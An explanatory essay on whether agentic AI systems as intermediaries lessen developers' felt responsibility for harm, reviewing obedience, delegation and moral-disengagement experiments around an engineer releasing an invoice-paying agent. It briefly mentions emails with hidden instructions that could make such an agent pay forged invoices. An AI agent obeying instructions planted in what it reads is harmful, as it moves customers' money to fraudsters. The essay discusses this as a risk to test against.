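# Do automated intermediaries reduce the responsibility developers feel for downstream harm?

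## The question, and why an intermediary might change what people feel

People often harm others through something or someone else. A manager gives an order that a subordinate carries out, or a company sells a product that a customer misuses. Psychologists and economists have long suspected that the person at the start of such a chain feels less responsible for the harm at its end and takes less care to prevent it. An *intermediary* is the person, machine or chance device (such as a die) that stands between someone's choice and its effect on others. A new kind of intermediary is the *agentic system*, an AI system that takes actions over several steps, with tools and limited human approval, to reach a goal that someone gave it. Its developers decide once that it is ready for release, and it then acts many times on people they will never meet. The question is whether this arrangement makes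 developers feel less responsible for harm, and whether they then make laxer safety choices.

Suppose an engineer at a small software company has built an agent that reads a customer's email, answers routine messages and pays invoices. It works well in demonstrations. She can release it today with broad permissions, which let it write to anyone and pay any invoice under $5,000 without asking. Or she can spend two more weeks testing it against forged invoices and emails with hidden instructions, and narrow its permissions where it fails. Waiting would cost her a bonus. Releasing it now would put most of the risk on others, such as a customer whose money goes to a fraudster. She faces a *safety choice*, a decision that trades the developer's time, money or product features against the risk of harm to others.

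### Being responsible, being held responsible, feeling responsible

Suppose the developer releases the agent today, and a month later it pays a forged invoice. Whether she *is* responsible is a question for ethics and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions on which most accounts agree: the person's action is causally connected to the outcome, she could have known and considered the possible consequences, and she was free to act otherwise. Whether other people *hold* her responsible is a separate, factual question, and *assigned responsibility* is how much they blame or punish someone for an outcome. *Felt responsibility* is how much a person regards an outcome as her own doing and hers to answer for, which researchers usually measure by asking her. The fourth thing to distinguish is her behavior, which here means whether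 she tests the agent.

Each of these can easily occur without the others. The engineer might feel no responsibility and still lose a lawsuit. She might feel terrible about a loss that no amount of testing would have prevented. She might also test for the full two weeks only because she fears her customers' lawyers, without feeling responsible at all. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) distinguished duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. He argued that the most effective functionaries in harmful enterprises have a strong sense of duty but no sense of accountability for those effects. An engineer who works late to meet a launch date may seem very responsible to her manager, but we can infer little from that about how she regards the customer's $5,000.

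### The chain from model to victim

A *developer* is anyone who designs, trains, configures or releases an AI system, and the engineer's product has at least two. Another firm, the model developer, trained the language model on which the agent runs. The engineer is the agent builder, who connected that model to an inbox and a bank account and wrote its permissions. An accounting firm, the *deployer*, offers the agent to its clients as part of a service. A client, the *user*, gives it tasks. A *principal* is anyone who hands a task or a decision to an intermediary. The client is the agent's principal when she tells it to pay the month's bills, and the engineer was its principal earlier, when she let it decide which invoices look genuine.

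A machine, two sets of people and a good deal of luck therefore separate the engineer from the victim, since a forged invoice may or may not arrive. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of saying who was responsible for what when many people contributed to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

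That makes it harder to assign responsibility afterwards. It could also change what the engineer feels beforehand, through several mechanisms that lead to different predictions about machines.

### Diffusion

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person feels less responsible when several people could act or contribute. The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané gave the classic account in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), which set out to explain why witnesses to an emergency fail to help. They argued that a lone witness bears all the pressure to intervene, while several witnesses share both the pressure and the potential blame. A witness who cannot see what the others are doing can also assume that one of them has already acted.

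To test this, they put students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom. One supposed participant was a recording of someone who said they were prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Of the 13 students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% reported the emergency before the recorded voice cut off. That fell to 62% of the 26 students who believed one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who believed four others were. Average response times across the three groups rose from 52 to 93 to 166 seconds.

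The groups were small, but the trend is steep. What the experiment tells us about *feelings* is less clear. Afterwards the students ticked off thoughts that had crossed their minds, and the lists did not differ significantly between conditions. Those in the larger groups said they had known that others were present and that it had made no difference to them. Darley and Latané inferred lower felt responsibility from slower action, and their subjects did not report it. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, which does not look like indifference. So conduct can shift with no change that the person notices, and a survey of engineers could miss the effect altogether. (Whether bystanders behave this way outside the laboratory is a separate matter.)

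In the engineer's case, the other listeners are the model developer and the accounting firm. She may assume that the developer trained the model to resist hidden instructions and that the firm checks permissions before it switches anything on. Each of them may likewise assume that she has taken precautions.

### Moral disengagement

In Bandura's theory, people acquire moral standards and keep to them largely because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But this self-censure has to be activated, and people have many ways of preventing that. Bandura called these ways *moral disengagement* and described eight, of which diffusion is one. The examples below are invented for the engineer's case, and only interviews could show whether developers talk like this.

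| Form | How it works | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the conduct as serving a worthy end | Small firms are drowning in paperwork, and every week of delay hurts them |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the conduct a harmless name | The untested release is an "early-access beta" and a stolen payment an "edge case" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the conduct beside something worse | A rival's agent shipped with no spending limit at all |
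| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the outcome as the doing of someone or something else in the chain | Management picked the date, and the model picked the invoice |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the outcome over many contributors | Forty people worked on this product |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimises or disbelieves the harm | Nobody has reported a loss, and banks reverse bad payments anyway |
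| Dehumanization | Strips the victims of human qualities | The people who lose money appear on a dashboard as a failure rate of 0.2% |
| Attribution of blame | Faults the victims or the circumstances | Anyone who grants full access without reading the screen has only themselves to blame |

Some of these mechanisms fit software better than others. Bandura's examples of dehumanization are camp guards and torturers, and a failure rate on a dashboard is a much weaker example. In the studies he cites on displacement, above all Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, people displace responsibility upwards, to an authority who orders the harm and openly accepts responsibility for it. An engineer who blames the model displaces it downwards, onto something she configured herself, which the theory covers only by extension.

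A different part of the theory describes the engineer's position better. Bandura observed that disengagement is easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out and see the results. He also noted that people at the top deliberately stay uninformed, and don't ask obvious questions because the answers would incriminate them. Testing the agent for two weeks is a way of asking such a question. If the tests show that it pays one forged invoice in ten, the engineer can no longer release it without feeling uneasy.

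### Pivotality

Diffusion, as Darley and Latané described it, concerns what people feel. A related mechanism, *pivotality*, requires no change in feeling. It is how much one person's choice determines the outcome, and someone who is not pivotal may correctly conclude that her restraint would achieve little.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, built an experiment around this reasoning. Participants could take €10 and have a laboratory mouse killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. Some decided alone. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Suppose the deaths matter *c* times as much to a participant as the €10, and she thinks the probability that she is pivotal, meaning that her own refusal would save the mice, is *p*. If she refuses, she loses the €10 for certain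 but saves the mice only with probability *p*, so she takes the money if *pc* ≤ 1, or *c* ≤ 1/*p*. If she thinks *p* is 20%, she will refuse only if the deaths matter more than five times as much to her as the money.

Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% in the groups, where every mouse died. The difference is modest and only just significant (p = 0.04), though it reappeared when the researchers replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer. Within the groups, people who thought their choice was unlikely to decide the outcome were much more likely to take the money (rank correlation −0.54). Falk and colleagues asked about these beliefs just after the decision, so some participants may have been excusing what they had already done. But uninvolved spectators of the charity version gave very similar estimates.

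They call the underlying excuse, "if I don't, someone else will," the replacement logic. The engineer can apply it to her competitors, who may be about to sell the same customers something worse. It is much harder to apply to her own agent, which pays nobody unless she releases it. A machine intermediary adds a step between her choice and the harm, but it would not have acted in her place.

The exact structure matters here, and theorists disagree about it. In *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, Engl (2022) measures a person's responsibility after the event as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the smallest number of other people's choices that would have to change to make that person's choice pivotal. If a committee of five hires someone by three votes to two, each supporter was pivotal and scores 1. If the vote was four to one, one other supporter would have had to switch for any given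 supporter to be pivotal, so each scores ½. Before the event, the measure is the expected value of this score, so it also depends on probabilities.

The $5,000 could have been stolen in two ways. In the first, the loss needed both the engineer's broad permissions and the accounting firm's failure to switch them off. Each party could have prevented it alone, so on Engl's measure each is fully responsible. In the second, either the engineer's permissions or a separate weakness in the underlying model would have been enough to cause the loss, and Engl gives each party ½. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count someone as responsible only if she could have guaranteed preventing the harm whatever the others did. By that test neither party is responsible in the second case, which they call a responsibility gap. By contrast,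 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that anyone who helped cause a harm she had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, and that responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. On his view, each party owes the customer a full explanation.

In Engl's experiment, 99 participants judged a person whose choice led to an outcome together with someone else's. When the outcome needed both choices, 58% called the person "very" responsible. When either choice would have sufficed, 35% did, and only 6% said "not at all". In a further scenario, with 60 participants, the person's choice was pivotal in both versions, but it had looked 90% likely to produce the outcome in one and 10% likely in the other. The share answering "very" fell from 88% in the first version to 27% in the second. People's judgments therefore depended on whether the outcome needed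 the person's choice and how probable the outcome had looked, not only on the number of contributors. Because participants judged a stranger in an abstract story, these results are evidence about the responsibility people assign to others, not about what an engineer feels when she judges herself and has a stake in the answer.

### Control, foresight and self-image

She also gives up some control. Psychologists use *sense of agency* for the experience of causing and controlling an event through one's own action, and she plausibly keeps little of it when a program acts weeks later in an inbox she has never seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computing technology lets people act across great distances of space and time, that they may not know whom they affect, and that this can reduce the responsibility they feel. The designers of an automated decision system settle in advance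 how it will decide and rarely see what happens to the people it affects. Bandura cites Milgram's experiments, where fewer people obeyed an order to hurt someone as the victim's pain became more evident to them. He adds that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly when they cannot see the harm, which matters for any theory based on responsibility alone.

Being unable to foresee harm is a better excuse than being unable to see the victims, because nobody can list in advance everything a language model might do with a strange email. It is still a poor excuse in this case, because the engineer could find out more by doing the testing she is thinking of skipping. If she cannot predict what her agent will do, she has, if anything, a stronger reason to spend the two weeks testing it.

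The last mechanism is what economists call *moral wiggle room*. Most people want money and also want to think well of themselves, and uncertainty may let them act selfishly while still believing they are fair. On this account, the engineer already wants to release when she judges her responsibility, and she uses the model's opacity and the accounting firm's carefulness to justify a low estimate. Telling her that she is responsible would then do little good, since she would find another excuse. Removing the uncertainty, for example by making the tests compulsory and showing her the results, should do more.

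### An illustrative rule

A simple rule shows how these mechanisms fit together. It is an illustration and not an empirical finding. The engineer skips the safety step if

*g* > *w* · *r* · *H* + *s*

where *g* is what she gains by skipping it, *w* is her concern for others (how much a dollar of their loss weighs against a dollar of her own), *r* is her felt share of responsibility, from 0 to 1, *H* is the expected harm that the step would prevent, and *s* is the sanction she expects for skipping it, in blame, penalties or lost business. Engl's model of a person who cares about her own responsibility has a similar form. It adds to her payoff a term that multiplies her concern, her causal responsibility and how bad she judges the event to be. It handles punishment by others separately.

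Suppose that releasing now is worth $4,000 to the engineer, that she counts a stranger's $1 loss as a 25-cent loss of her own, and that she expects sanctions worth $500. The first release goes to 1,000 customers, and testing would spare each an expected loss of $20, so *H* is $20,000.

| Situation | *g* | *r* | *H* | *w* · *r* · *H* + *s* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She feels fully responsible | $4,000 | 1 | $20,000 | $5,500 | Tests |
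| She feels half responsible | $4,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $3,000 | Releases |
| Half responsible, ten times the customers | $4,000 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $25,500 | Tests |
| The same, with ten times the gain | $40,000 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $25,500 | Releases |

With 1,000 customers, she skips the tests once *r* falls below 0.7, so a moderate drop in felt responsibility is enough to change her decision. With 10,000 customers, *r* has to fall below 0.07. A single release that reaches many people increases the potential harm as well as her distance from them. Unless her own gain grows as fast as the harm, her felt responsibility has to fall almost to zero before she skips the tests. This is a reason to doubt that feeling less responsible will by itself make her careless.

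The arithmetic assumes that her concern grows in proportion to the harm, which may not be true. Falk and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that concern does grow with harm. They estimate from a fitted model that 8.9% of people deciding alone would have accepted €10 to have eight mice killed, whereas 46.0% accepted it to have one killed. But those people had watched a video of mice dying. A developer who sees customers only as a number on a dashboard may not care ten times as much about ten thousand as about one thousand.

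Under this rule, an experiment can also easily mislead, because conduct can become more careless while *r* stays the same. This happens when low pivotality lowers *H*, which counts only the harm that the engineer's own care would prevent, or when an intermediary hides her from view and so lowers *s*.

### The opposite prediction

The mechanisms so far all reduce felt responsibility, but there is a decent argument that using a machine can also increase it. When the engineer relies on the accounting firm to check permissions, she relies on people who can refuse, apologise and pay damages, and she can place part of the blame on them if they fail. She cannot shift blame to an agent in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers reject holding present computers morally responsible, some because they think a thing that cannot suffer cannot be punished.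 Jiang and Naumov write that responsibility for what artificial agents do should for now probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If the engineer agrees, replacing a human assistant with a machine leaves her as the nearest person who can answer for the payment, and *r* should rise.

Kiener extends the argument with the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what he did, and Kiener thinks the engineers, testers, executives and users behind a harmful AI system are in the same position. But he acknowledges that if dozens of people must answer, it is impractical to call on them all and unfair to pick out a few. An engineer who understood this could accept that she is answerable and still expect that nobody will ask, which in the rule means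 a high *r* and a low *s*.

These arguments are about where responsibility belongs, but people's feelings may not follow them. Some people treat computers as if they were moral agents, and someone who can be angry with a program can presumably also blame it. Only experiments can settle whether machines lower, raise or don't change how responsible people feel.

### Four links

For automated intermediaries to make developers less careful by making them feel less responsible, four things have to be true together.

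1. An intermediary lowers felt responsibility. To test this, researchers vary what stands between a choice and its victim and ask people how responsible they feel. Slower or more selfish behaviour does not establish it, as the seizure experiment shows.

2. Lower felt responsibility changes conduct. Here researchers need a choice with real costs. Two standard tasks are the *dictator game*, in which one player alone decides how to split money with a passive recipient, and the *die-roll task*, in which people roll a die in private and the experimenter pays them by the number they report, so that lying pays. The difficulty is to show that the feeling did the work, and not a lower chance of being pivotal or of being caught.

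3. This holds for machines. A subordinate or a fellow bystander can take a share of the blame, and a coin can at least pass for bad luck. A program that the person configured herself may do neither.

4. It holds for engineers at work. Most participants in these experiments are students who decide once, anonymously, for a few euros. The engineer has colleagues, a contract, a reputation and a legal department. She also has a launch date, and the people who might lose their money are not in the building.

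## Experiments in which another person carries out or shares the decision

If intermediaries ever make people feel less responsible for the harm their choices cause, human intermediaries should, because they can take some of the blame. The oldest evidence comes from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran in Connecticut in 1961 and 1962.

### Further from the switch

In Milgram's standard arrangement, a participant called the teacher reads word pairs to a learner in the next room and is told to give him an electric shock for each mistake, increasing in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner is an actor who receives no shocks, but he groans, screams, demands to be released and finally falls silent, while an experimenter tells the teacher to continue. Of 40 participants, 25 continued to 450 volts.

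Milgram ran more than twenty variations of his obedience experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results. In one variation, the participant only read out the word pairs while an actor posing as another participant pressed the shock switch. Of the 40 participants, 37 continued to the end. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reports that they excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible. He thought this arrangement was common in complex societies, where most people are one link in a long chain.

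Distance from the switch may not explain all of the jump from 62.5% to 92.5%, because the participant now also had an obedient companion. When Milgram left the participant at the switch and had actors urge him to obey, 29 of 40 (72.5%) did. A participant who only read aloud could also reason that his refusal would stop nothing, since the other man could have read the words himself. Haslam and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 21 of the variations, with 740 participants. After allowing for group pressure and other features, they found that having someone else at the switch multiplied the odds of full obedience by about nine. But only one group of 40 people had someone else at the switch, so the model can't separate the effect of that feature from anything else peculiar to the group.

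Physical distance from the victim also increased obedience. With the learner in another room, 26 of 40 teachers went to 450 volts if they could not hear his voice, and 25 did if they could. Sixteen did when he sat in the same room, and 12 did when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Authority mattered at least as much. When teachers could choose the level themselves, only one of 40 went to 450 volts, and the average shock was below 60 volts. When the experimenter left and told the teacher to carry on alone, nine of 40 continued to 450 volts. Distance therefore made people more willing to go along with harm that somebody was demanding, but these results give no reason to think that distance alone would make them harmful. The engineer with the invoice agent may have a manager who wants a launch, but she also chooses many of the settings herself.

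Kilham and Mann (1974) ran an Australian version of Milgram's experiment that split the teacher's job between a transmitter, who passed on the experimenter's orders, and an executant, who pressed the switch. Transmitters went to the maximum shock more often than executants. According to Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, 28% of executants went to the maximum (40% of the men and 16% of the women), the lowest rate in any standard version of the experiment. So few may have obeyed because their orders came from an actor they believed was another participant.

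*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* reports a more recent experiment, with real shocks, in which people also relayed orders. The experimenter ordered a shock on 30 of 60 trials, and 40 participants passed on an average of 24.6 of those orders to the person who would deliver the shock. Twelve participants said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them to spare the victim.

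The engineer, however, mostly gives instructions and seldom relays them. In an unpublished dissertation that Blass describes, Shelton (1982) gave participants the experimenter's role after they had read a detailed summary of Milgram's work. Each supervised a teacher who grew anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains and begged to stop. The participants knew that the learner was an actor but not that the teacher was one too, so they believed the teacher's distress was real. Despite that distress and what they had read about the effect of authority, 22 of the 24 ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts.

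### What Milgram's participants felt

Milgram proposed that an obedient person comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. In this "agentic state", the person feels responsible *to* the authority but "feels no responsibility for the content of the actions that the authority prescribes". If this explanation were right, the experiments would be direct evidence that being part of a chain removes felt responsibility.

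The conversations that Milgram recorded are less clear. One participant, whom he called Fred Prozi, asked at 180 volts who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi went on. At 375 volts Prozi stood up, worried that the learner was no longer answering, and soon asked again whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. His asking twice suggests that he still felt some himself. Another participant, Gretchen Brandt, said that she did not want to be responsible for any harm, and she refused to go beyond 210 volts. Both treated responsibility as something they still had, although only Prozi asked someone else to take it.

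Later researchers have mostly turned away from Milgram's account. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) calls it "increasingly unconvincing". *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012) proposes that obedient participants identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals, and actively worked towards those goals. *Shock Treatment* (2015) adds historical research on Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whom Milgram's readers often saw as the typical thoughtless functionary. That research suggests that he and others like him knew what they were doing and believed in it. On this reading, people can feel entirely responsible for harm and be proud of the cause it serves, which is closer to what Bandura called moral justification than to displacement of responsibility.

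Haslam and Perry (2014) instead emphasise coercion, arguing that the participants were alone and without allies in a laboratory with someone who bullied them. The tapes show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press them to continue. Haslam and colleagues add that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that Milgram described some variations in his notes as hard to take seriously.

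The psychologist Don Mixon made a related objection, which Blass recounts. A scientist had assured participants that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and many may have trusted him. When Mixon read people descriptions of the procedure and asked them to predict the results, the share who expected complete obedience ranged from none, if the description made the danger plain, to 90%, if it played the danger down. V. Lee Hamilton replied that the participants still did what they did, and compared them to employees who make an unsafe product and assume that their company would not really endanger customers for profit. This may be the most useful interpretation of Milgram's experiments for the engineer, who might release the agent without disowning the consequences because she trusts that somebody would have objected if it were dangerous.

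### Passing on an unfair choice

Economists have studied intermediaries with smaller stakes and better controls. In the main experiment in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played in groups of four: a dictator, a possible delegate and two recipients. Each group had 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair split gave 9 each to the dictator and the delegate and 1 each to the recipients. The dictator could choose the split herself or hand the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse. The delegate had the same financial interest as the dictator and no special skill, so the usual reasons for delegating were absent.

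In some versions one recipient, drawn at random, could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Recipients stated in advance what they would do in every case. When the dictator chose the unfair split, they took an average of 4.27 points from her and 0.75 from the delegate. When she delegated and the delegate chose it, they took 1.31 from her and 3.96 from the delegate. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when a recipient could. When recipients could punish, delegating earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

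Why did the recipients spare the dictator? Bartling and Fischbacher propose that they hold each player responsible for her share of the increase in the probability of the unfair split. Let α be the probability that a dictator chooses the unfair split herself, δ the probability that she delegates, and β the probability that a delegate then chooses unfairly. Before anyone moves, the unfair split has probability α + δβ. Delegating changes this to β, and the delegate's unfair choice raises it to 1. If delegating raises the probability at all, the dictator's share of responsibility is

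(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ)

and the delegate has the rest. With the frequencies in the experiment (α = 0.17, δ = 0.56, β = 0.4), the probability starts at 0.394 and delegating lifts it to 0.4, so the dictator's share is about 1%.

This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. Still, recipients punished dictators more than it suggests, taking 1.31 points from them, a quarter of what they took from the two players together. Engl's measure overstates the dictator's share of the blame. Under it, both players are fully responsible because either could have prevented the unfair split by choosing differently, yet recipients took three times as much from the delegate as from the dictator. They put most of the blame on whoever made the last free choice.

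When groups played ten rounds with changing partners, recipients continued to punish mainly the delegate, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Letting a die decide also reduced the dictator's punishment, though by less than delegating to a person did.

These results don't show how responsible the dictators felt. The punishment points measure the responsibility that recipients assigned. The rise in delegation shows that dictators expected punishment and avoided it, but a dictator who felt fully responsible could also have delegated to protect her earnings. If delegation had mainly eased people's consciences, it should have been popular without punishment too. It wasn't, but that may be because the delegate might choose fairly and so reduce the dictator's earnings. In the rule for the engineer's choice, delegation lowered *s*,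 the sanction she expects, but the results don't show whether it changed *r*, the share of responsibility she feels.

Nor did the escape from blame clearly lead to more harm:

| Version | Dictator chose unfairly | Delegate chose unfairly | All unfair splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment, no delegation | 65% | – | 65% |
| No punishment, delegation possible | 66% | 14% | 80% |
| Punishment, no delegation | 38% | – | 38% |
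| Punishment, delegation possible | 17% | 22% | 39% |

When punishment was possible, recipients were about as likely to get the unfair split whether or not dictators could delegate. Many dictators who would have been selfish presumably delegated instead, but 60% of the delegates chose fairly, perhaps because they now faced the punishment. Without punishment, unfair splits rose from 65% to 80% when dictators could delegate, but this difference could easily be due to chance because each version had only about 35 groups.

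### Intermediaries without a real choice

The delegates in Zurich could have chosen a fair split, so blaming them was at least reasonable. But dictators can also shift blame onto an intermediary who can't prevent the harm. When the dictator could delegate only by letting the intermediary pick between two unfair splits, recipients punished the dictator less, and the intermediary more, than when the dictator picked one directly. Recipients did not punish the intermediary more when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two splits. Making a choice seems to have been enough to draw blame, even when both options were unfair to the recipient.

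In Coffman's (2011) *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, a dictator could share $10 with a recipient, or take some or all of the money from an intermediary, who had to pass on whatever was left. An observer could punish only the dictator. As Bartling and Fischbacher describe the result, observers punished a dictator who took the $10 from the intermediary less than one who kept it from the recipient. The recipient got nothing in both cases, and the dictator alone had decided that. This is closer to the engineer's situation than the Zurich game is, because nobody else took on the decision. It suggests that people blame indirect harm less even when they have no one else to blame.

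People may judge indirect harm less leniently when they consider it carefully. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge stories about harm done directly or through someone else. In one story, a drug company either raises the price of a cancer drug itself or sells the drug to a smaller firm that raises it. People who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it had gone through the smaller firm, but this leniency disappeared when people compared the two versions side by side. Indirectness therefore seems to reduce blame partly by drawing attention away from whoever acted first. Courts and accident investigators ask what else that person could have done, which is close to a side-by-side comparison, so they might judge an engineer who acted through an intermediary more harshly than casual news readers would.

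Delegating also reduces the credit people receive for a fair choice. In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) repeated the Zurich game online and found the same pattern of punishment. They also ran a version in which recipients could give points instead of taking them away. Dictators who chose the fair split themselves received larger rewards than those whose delegates chose it. A developer who wants to take pride in what her agent does well, and get credit for it, therefore has some reason not to present it as acting on its own.

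*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) gives the strongest evidence that delegating a decision can change how much harm people do. In its experiments, people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the proposed explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who delegates feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

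The outcome alone does not establish that explanation. A principal who can hire a different agent next time can look for a stingy one without asking for stinginess, and an agent who wants work has a reason to oblige. The dictators in Zurich could not choose their delegates, most of whom were fair under threat of punishment. The engineer is more like a principal who hires, because she picks the model, writes its instructions and can adjust it until it behaves as she likes.

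### What people feel when they give the orders

Milgram recorded conduct, as did Kilham and Mann, and the main result of Hamman and colleagues also concerns conduct. Coffman recorded blame, as did Paharia and colleagues, while Bartling and Fischbacher recorded both. To find out how responsible the person giving the orders feels, researchers have to ask that person.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied women in groups of three who took turns as commander, agent and victim. On each of 60 trials per condition, either the commander or the agent decided whether the victim would receive a real, painful electric shock, and the agent pressed the key. Each shock earned the agent, and usually the commander, five cents. Afterwards the participants rated how responsible they had felt in each role. The analysis included 35 participants in the first experiment and 31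 in the second.

| Role | Felt responsibility, first experiment | Felt responsibility, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who chooses freely | 89% | 83% |
| Agent who must follow orders | 41% | 37% |
| Commander whose orders the agent must follow | 81.5% | 90% |
| Commander whose choice reaches the agent at random | – | 64% |
| Commander whose orders the agent may ignore | – | 42% |

People felt much less responsible when they followed orders. They did not feel significantly less responsible when they gave binding orders than when they chose freely and pressed the key themselves. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that an intermediary lowers felt responsibility, because commanders rated their responsibility above 80% even though another person carried out their decision.

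The last row is the most relevant to agentic systems. Agents who were free to disobey did so about a third of the time, and commanders rated their own responsibility at less than half of what they reported for binding orders. The intermediary's discretion apparently lowered the rating, and an agentic system has a lot of discretion. But the commanders may also have judged their situation correctly, since an order that someone can ignore has less influence on the outcome. They also earned nothing from those shocks. The engineer gives up control over individual payments but keeps control over the permissions, the testing and the release, so it would be harder to justify her feeling that much less responsible.

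Self-reports are a weak measure because commanders know they ought to feel responsible, so Caspar and colleagues also measured the sense of agency indirectly. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they acted voluntarily, so participants estimated the time between the agent's key press and a tone that accompanied any shock. In the first experiment, agents' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they had chosen freely and 487 when they had followed orders. Commanders' estimates were almost identical when they had given the order (477) and when they had only watched (475), so by this measure giving the order did not increase their sense of agency.

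It would be rash to trust the commanders' delay estimates over their ratings of responsibility, because a commander could lack the sense of having caused a tone and still believe that they must answer for someone's pain. In the second experiment, commanders pressed a key of their own and judged the delay from that. Their estimates again did not differ between conditions, but their ratings of responsibility changed a great deal.

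The number of shocks participants gave did not follow either measure. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more as commanders than as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 of 60). In the second they gave fewer (31.3 against 36.3), although they again reported similar responsibility in the two roles. Caspar and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, and suggest that in the second experiment the victim could not tell whether the agent was obeying an order or acting on her own, so the agent could let the commander take the blame. If so, the prospect of blame affected behavior while felt responsibility stayed about the same, much as in Zurich.

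*Do I care if others lie?* (Kandul and Kirchkamp, 2016) provides indirect evidence about feelings from an experiment in which two senders advised a receiver which of five boxes to open. Either sender could leave the message to the other. When the senders' prize and the receiver's prize were in different boxes, so that senders could gain by lying, 31% of senders delegated, compared with 10% when everyone's prize was in the same box. In the different-box version, 47% of those whose own message was truthful delegated, compared with 27% of those whose own message was a lie. Since 79% of all messages in that version were lies, a truthful sender who delegated could expect to profit from the other sender's lie.

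The people drawn to an intermediary may be the scrupulous ones, who would otherwise have behaved well. The Zurich results without punishment fit this, though the samples are tiny. When dictators were allowed to delegate, the share who chose the unfair split themselves barely changed (65% without delegation, 66% with it), while the share who chose the fair split fell from 35% to 17%. If the same is true of developers, a conscientious engineer could be more tempted than a callous one to let an automated agent do what she would not do herself.

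In Kandul and Kirchkamp's experiment, people who delegated later gave more money to a stranger, although the researchers had expected delegation to ease their guilt and so reduce their giving. Perhaps the guilt remained, or perhaps people who feel guilt easily are both more likely to delegate and more generous. Either way, it is hard to say that the delegators had stopped caring. Kandul and Kirchkamp also cite a bribery experiment by Drugov and colleagues (2014), in which intermediaries made corruption easier by replacing a direct link with an indirect one, not by reducing responsibility for the outcome. Concern about outright blame can't fully explain delegation either. In an earlier version of the lying game, by Erat (2013), about 30% of senders delegated even though the receiver never learned who had sent the message.

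### Two people who decide together

An intermediary may also share a decision instead of taking it over. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, compared dictators who decided alone with dictators who decided in pairs. Of those who decided alone, 26% chose the selfish option, which gave them $6 and the recipient $1, over an option that gave both $5. In the pairs, the recipient was left with $1 only if both dictators chose the selfish option, and 65% of dictators chose it. There were only about twenty dictators in each condition, but the difference is large.

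Pivotality, which Falk and colleagues used to explain their mouse experiment, doesn't readily explain this result, because the payoffs differ. In the mouse experiment, a participant who took the money kept it whatever the others did, and only the harm depended on them. In the pairs, the dictator's gain depended on the other person too. If she thinks the other will be selfish with probability *q*, choosing selfishly gives her an extra dollar with probability *q* and costs the recipient four dollars with the same probability. The *q* cancels out, so she faces the same trade-off as a lone dictator, apart from the extra dollar for her partner. Someone who would refuse that trade alone should therefore refuse it in a pair. Most people didn't, which suggests a real diffusion of responsibility, or at least a readiness to use the other person as an excuse. Dana and colleagues observed only conduct,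 so any conclusion about how responsible people felt is again an inference.

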